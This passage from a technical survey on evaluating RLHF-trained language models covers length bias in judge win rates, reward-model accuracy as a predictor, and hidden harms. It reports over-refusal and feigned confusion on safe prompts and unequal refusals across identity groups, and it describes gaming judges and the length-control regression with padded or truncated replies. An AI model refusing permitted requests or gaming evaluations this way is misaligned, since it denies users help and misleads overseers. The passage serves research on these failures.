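| SimPO | 78.9% | 15 |
| DPO | 74.5% | 250 |
| Park and colleagues' length-regularised DPO | 69.0% | 246 |
| Iterative DPO | 53.5% | 254 |
| TDPO | 52.5% | 246 |

Writing more is neither necessary nor sufficient for winning on HH prompts, at least with this judge. The three best policies write the least. The bottom four would score about the same if length decided the win rate, but they range from 52.5 to 74.5 percent.

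A short reply can also win undeservedly. SimPO, which scores replies by average log probability per token, produced a policy that often left out necessary content. In one example, the chosen reply offers to give the person links, while the SimPO policy's whole reply is "Sure!" Lu and colleagues suspect that forcing the judge to pick one of two replies contributed to such wins.

### The judge's taste for length

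Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured length bias on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions with a GPT-4 judge. They prompted a GPT-4 model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, then compared each set of replies with the same model's standard replies. The win rate was 22.9 percent for the concise replies and 64.3 percent for the detailed ones. The concise prompt still asked for all the necessary information, so the 41-point difference is hard to justify by content alone.

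There is less evidence for HH prompts. When Shen and colleagues compared one of their policies with the held-out chosen replies, the policy won 67.7 percent of the comparisons judged by people and 75.3 percent of those judged by GPT-4. This gap could arise because GPT-4 favors long replies more than people do, but other biases in its judgments could also produce it, and the human sample was small.

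### Correcting for length during training

The most direct remedy is to penalize length in the reward. Singhal and colleagues added $\left(1 - \text{length}/N\right)s$ to each reward, where $s$ is the recent standard deviation of the rewards. With $N = 50$, the value used for RLCD, a 100-token reply loses one standard deviation. The average reply fell from 94 tokens to 72, and the policy won 44 percent of comparisons with ordinary PPO. The starting policy won 37 percent against the same opponent, so the penalty removed roughly half of PPO's gain. On the other two data sets, training with the penalty failed to converge.

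*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a more recent method that avoided such a loss. Ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's replies to a set of hard chatbot requests, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the reward to account for length kept the average at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Those replies were about 15 times as long as a typical HH reply, so there was more text to cut.

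DPO has no separate reward to penalise, so Park and colleagues put the penalty into the objective, which adds one term to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(h + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

Here $h$ is DPO's implied reward gap, which is zero before training, and $|y|$ is a reply's length in tokens. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen reply that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 inside the brackets. At the start of training, this raises the predicted preference for the chosen reply to 73 percent and lowers the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen reply is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The policy therefore learns most from pairs in which the worker preferred the shorter reply.

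On the HH data, this shortened the replies considerably and slightly raised the win rate, though not by a statistically significant amount. The win rate was close to 20 percent higher than that of an ordinary DPO policy with equally short replies. Lu and colleagues did not reproduce the shortening, since replies from their version of this method still averaged 246.28 tokens. They list the same average for TDPO, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

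Their own remedy, SamPO, corrects for length in DPO, where a reply's log ratio is a sum over its tokens. If training raises every token's log probability by 0.05, a 200-token reply has a log ratio of 10 and a 50-token reply has only 2.5, although they differ only in length. SamPO draws the same number of tokens at random from both replies, here 50, so both sums are about 2.5. It beat ordinary DPO by 8 points with replies less than half as long. The margin of error is about 7 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

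Other methods correct the reward model. Zhao and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then train the reward model to keep ranking the pairs well while making its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. The predicted reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a fixed penalty per token would penalize long replies too much. The correction lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by 0.4 points and raised the Gemma model's by 0.9. When the corrected Qwen model labelled pairs for DPO, the policy's average reply fell from 254 to 174 tokens and its win rate over the fine-tuned model rose from 61.7 to 67.3 percent. That test used prompts from AlpacaEval rather than HH.

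Shen and colleagues train a small second model on noisy inputs so that it absorbs simple patterns such as length, then discard it and keep the main one. The resulting policy beat ordinary PPO in 57 percent of human comparisons on HH prompts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, group replies by length and penalise differences in the distribution of scores between groups, but they ran their length tests only on another data set.

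None of these methods completely removes the link between a reward model's score and the length of the answer. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best corrected reward model still had a correlation of 0.468 between the two on a public benchmark.

### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Teams can also leave the policy alone and correct the measurement. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

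$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi \gamma_x\right)$$

$\Delta$ is the policy's reply length minus the comparison reply's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, so very large differences count little more than large ones. $\theta$ is the policy's general advantage, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$, and $\psi$ measures how much difficulty matters for this policy. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the *length-controlled win rate*.

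Suppose the fit gives $\theta = 0$, $\psi = 0$ and $\phi = 0.8$, and the tanh term is 0.5 on a typical prompt. The ordinary win rate is then $\sigma(0.4)$, or about 60 percent, and the length-controlled win rate is 50 percent.

This correction reduced the gap between concise and detailed GPT-4 from 41 points to 10. It also lowered the scores of wordy models and raised those of brief ones. For example, one policy trained with DPO fell from 34.9 to 30.0 percent, while an older GPT-4 rose from 15.8 to 30.2 percent. The ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with 38 models this improvement could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$).

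A model can also game the regression. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a GPT-4 model's replies to a few characters and left only the good ones at full length. With no limit on the size of $\phi$, the regression attributed the losses to short length and raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. Limiting $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2 percent. The regression is also harder to apply to HH prompts because AlpacaEval estimates each prompt's difficulty from more than 120 models. A team with three or four policies will probably have to drop the difficulty term.

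### When the longer reply is better

All these corrections try to remove the effect of length, which can also remove a real advantage. A person who asks for a recipe needs the quantities and the steps. If only one policy gives them, its reply is better because of the details that make it longer, and a win rate "at equal length" discounts that advantage. Zhao and colleagues concede that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between reward and length may not be zero.

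Attempts to remove length bias can over-correct. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods that Bu and colleagues studied: balancing the training pairs by length, and splitting the reward model's output into a length part and a quality part. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer reply. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also found over-correction in reward models whose developers had trained them to have no length bias.

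A correction for length should remove the effect of padding but keep the effect of useful detail. No formula based on token count can distinguish the two, so someone has to read a sample of the replies.

### Sorting the comparisons by length difference

A simple table shows whether the effect of answer length needs investigating. In this invented example, a policy wins 300 of 500 comparisons with the held-out replies.

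| Policy's reply compared with the held-out one | Comparisons | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 tokens shorter | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Within 20 tokens | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| 21 to 100 tokens longer | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| More than 100 tokens longer | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| All | 500 | 300 | 60% |

The policy's win rate is 60 percent overall but 50 percent among pairs of similar length. Its whole advantage comes from prompts where it wrote the longer response.

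The advantage may still be real. The margin of error on the 150 pairs of similar length is 8 points, so the policy could still have a modest lead there. The rows also contain different prompts. Replies of similar length may come mostly from greetings and simple questions, where neither policy can do much better than the other, while the longer replies may answer requests that need detail.

To test whether the judge prefers detail or padding, the team can take 100 of the longer winning replies, cut the repetition and filler without removing any information, and have the judge compare them again. If the policy still wins about as often, the detail probably explains its wins. If its win rate drops towards 50 percent, the judge was rewarding padding.

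A paper that reports a win rate on the HH data should give the mean and median length of the policy's replies, the starting policy's replies and the comparison replies, all counted with the same tokenizer. It should also break down the win rate by length difference, separately for helpful and harmless prompts, and give the number of comparisons in each group.

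## Testing whether reward accuracy predicts the win rate

Suppose a policy writes a bad reply 1 percent of the time, and a reward model wrongly gives that reply the highest score but ranks everything else correctly. On pairs sampled from the policy, the reward model ranks them wrongly only when exactly one of the two replies is the bad one. That happens in $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or about 2 percent of pairs, so its accuracy is 98 percent. With best-of-128 sampling, however, the chance that at least one reply is bad, and that a bad reply is therefore selected, is $1 - 0.99^{128}$, or 72 percent.

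A second hypothetical reward model scores the best 1 percent of replies above all the others and scores the rest at random, so its accuracy is 51 percent. The table shows how often each model's pick would beat a random reply from the same policy if the judge always preferred the better reply.

| Replies to choose from | 98% accurate, overrates one bad reply | 51% accurate, recognises the best replies |
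|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 77% | 51% |
| 16 | 80% | 57% |
| 128 | 28% | 86% |

The more accurate model is far better at choosing among 16 replies but far worse at choosing among 128. Accuracy on random pairs weights every pair equally, while stronger optimisation puts more weight on the highest-scoring replies.

### Why only a form of win rate fits preference data

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) sets two conditions that a way of scoring a policy must meet to be consistent with people's comparisons of replies.

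- *Preference-consistency* covers the simplest case, with one prompt, one possible reply from the policy and one comparison reply. The score must rise with the probability that people prefer the policy's reply.
- *Prevalence-consistency* requires the score to weight each case by how often it occurs. If a policy behaves like policy A 70 percent of the time and like policy B otherwise, its score must be 0.7 times A's plus 0.3 times B's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of comparison replies.

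Any policy is a mixture of fixed replies, so the second condition turns its score into a weighted average over single cases. The first condition fixes what each case contributes, which is some increasing function $h$ of the preference probability. The score must therefore be

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big]$$

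With $h(p) = p$, this is the ordinary win rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with $h(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, it is the average reward gap between the policy and its opponent.

Accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't meet the second condition, because it counts replies that the policy may never write. Neither does the DPO loss, which can fall while the policy shifts probability to bad replies outside the pairs. Sampling fresh pairs from the policy throughout training would correct the weighting, but the loss would still measure how well the policy predicts the labels. If people are evenly split between two replies, the expected loss on that pair can't fall below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however good both replies are. Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise choosing DPO checkpoints by something other than the loss, such as the win rate.

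They also work out how much a model can gain by imitating chosen replies. If both replies in each pair come from the starting policy and the model learns the chosen ones perfectly, its win rate against the starting policy is

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_y\, \bar{p}(x,y)\big]$$

where $\bar{p}(x,y)$ is the average probability that people prefer reply $y$ to another reply from the same policy. If people agree on a strict ranking of many replies, $\bar{p}$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12 and the win rate is two thirds. If all the replies are equally good, the variance is zero and imitation gains nothing.

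### How strong the two conditions are

The proof is short because its conditions are strong. A team could reasonably reject prevalence-consistency because it rules out any special concern for rare disasters. Giving dangerous advice once in 1,000 replies lowers a policy's ordinary win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The conditions also allow different choices of $h$, which can rank policies differently. Suppose people prefer policy A's reply with probability 0.6 on every prompt, and policy B's with probability 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.15 on the rest. A has the higher win rate (60 percent against 57), but B has the larger average reward gap (1.43 against 0.41).

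The theorem also has no condition on whose preferences are used. A win rate based on GPT-4 verdicts meets both conditions for GPT-4's preferences, but it can fail the first condition for people's preferences where people disagree with GPT-4.

The theorem's main limit here is that it concerns scores for policies, whereas reward accuracy is a score for a reward model. A measure can break both conditions and still predict the win rate well, so it would take experiments, not just the theorem, to show that reward accuracy is useless.

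### Thirty-six training runs on the HH data

Zhang and Ranganath fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on HH replies, trained a judge model and replaced the human labels with the judge's preferences. They then used the same judge to measure win rates against the fine-tuned model. The labels therefore always agree with the judge, so a training signal taken from the judge is perfectly accurate by construction.

They trained policies with PPO in 36 settings, combining three choices of $h$, four KL penalties and three sources of preferences. Each average below covers 12 settings.

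| Source of preferences during training | Accuracy | Average win rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 100% | 51.7% | 35.0%, 68.4% |
| A second, imperfect judge that compares pairs | 85.2% | 57.8% | 38.4%, 69.9% |
| An ordinary reward model | 81.4% | 55.9% | 33.8%, 70.5% |

The perfectly accurate signal had the lowest average, but results within each row vary so widely that the order of the averages means little. In 15 of the 36 settings, the trained policy lost to its starting policy more often than it won. Even the standard combination of a reward model and its usual objective ranged from 54.6 to 70.5 percent, depending on the KL penalty.

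Across these settings and a matching set on the OpenAssistant data set, only the training loss clearly tracked the win rate ($p = 0.00008$). The choice of $h$, the penalty and the source of preferences did not. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that how well they optimised the objective mattered more than which objective they chose.

This is good evidence that PPO was unreliable here, but the small $p$-value is only evidence that a relation exists, not a measure of its strength. A team also learns the training loss too late to use it for choosing a reward model. Oddly, three different HH settings have exactly the same win rate, 69.94 percent, with the same margin. Those policies may have collapsed onto the same few replies, or the table may contain a copying error.

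### Policies that rank pairs poorly

A policy's own accuracy, called *ranking accuracy*, is the share of test pairs in which it gives the chosen reply a higher probability than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports this accuracy for well-known models trained with RLHF or DPO. Most scored below 60 percent on common preference data, including the HH data.

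Long replies have low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so the researchers also averaged over length. On the AlpacaFarm validation data, four tuned models scored 53 to 54 percent with this correction and 40 to 42 percent without it.

Such low scores are far from what the training objective calls for. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the chosen reply, perfect training multiplies the starting policy's odds of that reply against the rejected one by

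$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is a factor of about 4,800. Chen and colleagues calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect training would give the four models, and found that their actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points lower.

DPO rarely reversed a ranking that the starting policy had wrong, because doing so requires a large drop in the loss on that pair. Suppose the log probability of the rejected reply starts out 10 higher than that of the chosen one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implied reward gap must exceed 1 before the order reverses, so the loss must drop from 0.69 to below 0.31. If the difference is 50, the loss must drop below 0.007. When a training log reports the accuracy of DPO's implied reward, the pair counts as correct as soon as the gap is above zero, long before the policy prefers the chosen reply.

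Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, while the policy was still close to its starting point. They became negatively correlated once the policy had moved far from it. A checkpoint chosen for its ranking accuracy could therefore come well after the one with the best win rate. Ranking accuracy here is calculated from the policy's own probabilities, so these results don't show how well a separate reward model's accuracy predicts win rate.

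### Accuracy and lost improvement

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested that link directly. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each on data with a different share of labels flipped. Each reward model served in turn as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect copies, giving 90 pairs.

For each combination, they compared a policy optimised with the copy to one optimised with the true standard. If optimising with the standard raises true quality by 2 points and optimising with the copy raises it by 1.5, the copy achieves 75 percent of the possible improvement. They then checked whether more accurate copies achieved a larger share of the possible improvement.

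Copies of the reward model with higher accuracy tended to produce policies with higher win rates. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that ranking the copies by accuracy gave the same order as ranking them by win rate. But copies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

If the noise were independent and normally distributed, as discussed earlier, accuracy would predict the outcome exactly. The correlation between the learned reward and true quality would be $\rho = \sin\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$, where $A$ is the accuracy on random pairs. A share $\rho^2$ of any rise in the learned reward would be a rise in true quality, and best-of-N would achieve a share $\rho$ of the improvement possible with a perfect reward model.

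| Accuracy against true quality | Share of the rise in reward that is real | Share of a perfect model's best-of-N improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Wen and colleagues found cases that didn't fit this relation. When one reward model was the standard, true quality hardly fell as best-of-N drew more replies. When another was the standard, it dropped noticeably for nearly all the copies, although their accuracy was similar. Those copies' errors must have included something worse than independent noise, such as systematically overrating certain replies.

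The choice of test pairs also mattered. The most predictive pairs for best-of-N contained a middling reply and a poor one, while those for PPO contained a very good reply and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring replies. Sampling the test replies from the policy's own model didn't consistently improve prediction. Rewriting the test prompts to differ from those used to optimise the policy weakened the PPO correlation.

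Calibration error barely predicted lost improvement, with a correlation of only 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. Testing five replies per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for accuracy only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

The ten reward models differed mainly in how many labels the researchers had flipped at random. Public reward models also differ in their base model, data and blind spots, so these correlations are probably higher than a team would see when choosing among them.

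### The claim that moderate accuracy is best

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. The researchers used PPO to train three models from the older T5 family to answer ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, and the researchers varied their accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps.

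| Quality scored | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the reward model used as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

In all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range. The researchers suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting.

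The evidence for a paradox is weak. The judges were barely more accurate than the best reward models under test, and no person compared the resulting answers. The researchers also picked the best-performing policies from many combinations of reward model and training step. If most of the reward models had moderate accuracy, the best result would probably come from one of them by chance. The researchers acknowledge using only one data set and one reward model architecture.

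The best reward model for relevance gave higher and more varied rewards than the most accurate one, but for factuality, the best model's rewards varied less than the most accurate one's.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why variation in the rewards matters. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but PPO and similar methods also use the size of the scores. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

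The relevant quantity is the *reward variance* for a given prompt and policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Suppose the policy writes three replies to the basil question equally often. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Both models rank the replies correctly, but the second model's scores have 2,500 times the variance. Multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would fix this case, but it wouldn't be sensible if that model already gave widely spread scores to replies the policy rarely writes, because those scores would also spread 50 times further.

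Razin and colleagues proved that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so they also ran experiments with ordinary training.

They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, and treated a strong public reward model as the true standard. They trained five reward models, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy itself, and made a sixth by compressing the standard's scores without changing their order. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they measured the values in the table below for the starting policy. The table omits two of the five learned models.

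| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on other models' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, no pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True standard | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True standard, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

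The squeezed reward was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. For the first couple of passes through the data, even training on the true standard worked less well than training on a learned reward. With longer training, the learned rewards stopped helping sooner than the true standard did, and some began to lower true quality.

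After one pass, the correlation with the rise in true quality was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own replies and −0.51 for accuracy on other models' replies. Averaging variance and accuracy gave a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. They show that accuracy can be misleading, but as Razin and colleagues point out, the negative correlations can't be assumed to hold for a typical set of reward models.

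High reward variance doesn't guarantee the largest gain in true quality either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy scored lowest on RewardBench, at 65.4. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own reward but not in true quality. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every team.

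Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't have the variance problem. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

### Where accuracy predicts well

The best evidence for accuracy as a predictor comes from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one right reply and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25 percent on most of it. They tested 113 reward models on it, then used each model to choose among 16 replies to each question from seven other benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, facts, reasoning and instructions. Across the models, the correlation between the average score on RewardBench 2 and the average score on the other seven benchmarks was 0.87.

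That is a strong result for best-of-16. However, most of those questions have checkable answers, and the opening example shows that accuracy can predict well at 16 replies and badly at 128. The 113 models also ranged from poor to excellent, so the correlation is less useful for choosing between two good models.

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 different reward models. The benchmark helped identify the poor reward models. Policies trained with reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 were about equally good, and roughly level with a policy trained by DPO on the same preference data.

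Some reward models with top scores trained poor policies. The worst drops came when the reward model and policy had different lineages, which can happen even within one model family. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model but were trained differently afterward, and reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy. Performance also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the published model directly. A team working on the HH data would follow this advice by training a reward model from its own starting policy.

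This also explains why small differences in HH accuracy predict the win rate so poorly. Reward models trained on the HH data mostly score in the low seventies, so a team usually has to choose among decent models, and in that range the win rate after PPO barely changed with accuracy.

A benchmark closer to the task doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models preferred replies suited to a particular user. Rankings on their benchmark correlated at 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results, higher than rankings on two older sets of personalised comparisons. They call the benchmark a faithful predictor, but with six reward models, a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

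### Which errors hold a policy back

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (April 2026), the most detailed account of reward errors, classifies them by how they affect a policy during reinforcement learning.

Giving a high score to a bad reply is harmful, but many other errors make little difference. A wrong score for a reply the policy rarely writes has almost no effect. If a reply scores below the policy's average, training will usually make it less likely, whether its score is slightly too low or far too low.

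Surprisingly, some reward model errors are beneficial, such as giving a low score to a mediocre reply. Suppose the policy writes an excellent reply 5 percent of the time, a mediocre one 50 percent of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is then 0. In a simple model of training, the push towards a reply is its probability multiplied by its advantage over the average. This is $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ for the excellent reply and $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ for the mediocre one, eight times as much. The policy therefore learns to write mostly mediocre replies and can take a very long time to move beyond them. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre reply at −1, the policy moves straight towards the excellent one.

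The same error would hurt best-of-N, because in a batch with no excellent reply, the reward model would no longer rank the mediocre reply above the bad ones. So whether an error is harmful depends on the method as well as the reward model.

The researchers used this analysis to adjust the accuracy measure. For example, the policy's average reward on a prompt might be 1.0, while the reward model scores the chosen reply 0.2 and the rejected one 0.6. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under the adjusted measure, because training would push the policy away from both replies.

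They tested the measure with 13 public reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The pattern was similar when a GPT model judged win rates against the starting policy, so the weak correlations weren't caused only by using a reward model to measure quality.

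The choice of prompts made a larger difference. Accuracy on the prompts used for reinforcement learning predicted policy quality much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with it in these tests. This fits other findings: Malik and colleagues saw a drop when training prompts didn't match, and Wen and colleagues found weaker PPO correlations after rewriting prompts. A high score on a general benchmark is therefore a poor reason to choose a reward model for HH dialogue.

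### Choosing a reward model

A team with several candidate reward models can narrow them down before any full training run.

1. **Test accuracy on the policy's own replies.** Sample 16 replies to each of 200 helpful and 200 harmless prompts like those used in training. Have people compare one random pair per prompt, and see how often each reward model agrees. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about six points, so this test can reject a clearly worse model but can't rank close ones.
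2. **Read the replies with the highest scores.** For 50 prompts, sample as many replies as the final method will choose from, such as 128, and read each reward model's top pick. In the opening example, 200 random pairs would reveal about four errors, while the 50 top picks would include about 36 bad replies. For PPO, have people also compare high-scoring replies with middling ones, and repeat the test on a policy that has already had some training.
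3. **Check the reward variance.** For each prompt, calculate the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's 16 replies. Divide it by the variance of the same model's scores over replies to that prompt from several different models, then average the results. This needs no human labels. A candidate with a much lower ratio than the others will probably teach slowly under PPO, but it may still suit best-of-N.
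4. **Run a small trial with the remaining two or three.** For PPO, train a short run with at least two random seeds for each reward model, using the same settings, and compare the policies directly. For best-of-N, no training is necessary. Let the reward models choose from the same replies and judge only the prompts on which their choices differ. If two models agree on 300 of 500 prompts, 200 comparisons are enough. Keep these prompts out of the final win rate test.

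## Measuring the harm, refusals and errors that a win rate hides

Suppose a team compares replies from two policies with the held-out replies to the same 1,000 prompts. The old policy wins half its comparisons and gives dangerous advice once. The new policy gives dangerous advice ten times, and the judge counts each case as a loss. If the new policy wins 580 of the other 990 comparisons, its win rate is still 58 percent, and most papers would report an improvement of eight points.

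A win rate counts a reply that gives a lethal dosage and a reply that gives a dull recipe as equally bad, because each loses one comparison. Bai and colleagues saw a similar problem in training, where they used the reward model's score directly as the reward. They wrote that there was no good reason for this choice, and that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst replies.

A reply can win and still be unacceptable, because the held-out reply may have been worse. A judge who doesn't know a drug's correct dosage won't mark down a reply that gets it wrong, so a win rate can rise because the policy has become better at sounding right.

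### The chosen replies in the harmless part

A win rate is hardest to interpret when the response it is compared against is poor, as it usually is in the harmless part of the HH data. Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 of these conversations to develop categories, then sorted a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen conversations by hand.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Someone calls old people a burden, and the model says this sounds unfair and offers to talk about it |
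| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Someone asks for a list of perverse words, and the model outputs the placeholder "one of the words from the list" |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Someone wants to employ a person illegally, and the model suggests buying a slave on the dark web |

With about 4,200 conversations, the sampling error is at most 1.5 points. The readers' judgment is a larger source of doubt. On 400 conversations with two sets of labels, agreement was 0.50 after correction for chance, which with these shares means the labels matched about 70 percent of the time. One disagreement concerned a reply that wished the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational, which one reader called harmful and another acceptable. The totals hardly moved, though, with 54 acceptable replies in one set and 60 in the other. (The second set of published counts adds up to 413, so at least one of them is wrong.)

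Given these shares, the held-out replies are easy to beat. A policy that answers every red-teaming prompt with the same one-line refusal would have a win rate of 66 percent if it beat every harmful reply, tied with every unhelpful one and lost to every acceptable one.

The prompts also vary widely in seriousness. Some crowdworkers asked about violent crimes, while others asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The data don't record how serious each request was, so a test set drawn from them gives both kinds the same weight.

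Other safety data have similar problems. In BeaverTails, a larger set of safety comparisons, annotators judged 45 percent of the preferred replies harmful. Unlike the HH files, BeaverTails labels each reply as safe or unsafe, so a team can remove the harmful ones.

### Refusals after training on the full data

Chehbouni and colleagues then tested what models learn from these replies. They took three older models that had no extensive safety training, fine-tuned them on the chosen replies and then trained them with DPO. They trained one version of each model on only the helpful part of the data, one on all the data, and one on all the data except records whose prompts mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

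Each model wrote 25 replies to every prompt in XSTest, a public test set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts contain words that might lead a badly trained model to refuse.

| Model and training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large, full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large, identity terms removed | 23.2% | 49.2% |
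| Pythia-2.8B, helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B, full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B, identity terms removed | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT-2.7B, helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT-2.7B, full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT-2.7B, identity terms removed | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the full data made all three models refuse far more unsafe prompts, as intended. It also made GPT-2 refuse a third of the safe ones. Such refusals would barely lower a win rate on HH prompts, because few everyday questions sound alarming. If 2 percent of the test prompts sounded alarming and the policy refused a third of those, its win rate would fall by at most 0.7 percentage points.

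A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I am a computer program", so the count can include replies that don't explicitly refuse. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full data apologised, claimed not to understand the question and asked the person to rephrase it. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 percent of GPT-2's replies after training on the full data, compared with 0.1 percent after training on the helpful part alone. The models had probably learned to imitate the failures that make up much of the harmless part.

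A false claim of confusion is as useless as a refusal to someone with a safe question, so the figures for safe prompts still measure a real loss of helpfulness. The figures for unsafe prompts are harder to trust because they probably overstate how well the models recognised danger, and phrase matching misses refusals that are worded differently. They also don't show how many of the remaining replies were harmful and how many were nonsense.

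The models are also small and old. Larger reward models are much better at learning from a mixture of helpful and harmless data, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would behave after the same training.

Half of the 100 papers that Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed describe models as becoming less helpful when they are made safer. The audit suggests that poor data cause much of this loss. Some conflict is unavoidable, since a model can't both give and withhold instructions for killing someone, but a model can explain how to end a contract without becoming less safe.

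### Unequal refusals for different groups

The auditors next inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe and 25 unsafe prompts about discrimination. After training on the full data, GPT-2 refused 92 percent of the safe prompts with "African American" and 88 percent of those with "Hispanic", but only 30 percent with "young" and 20 percent with "older".

The wording around the term was the same each time, so it can't explain the difference. Each figure comes from only 25 distinct prompts, so the gap between "young" and "older" might be chance, but the gap between "older" and "African American" is far too large to be chance.

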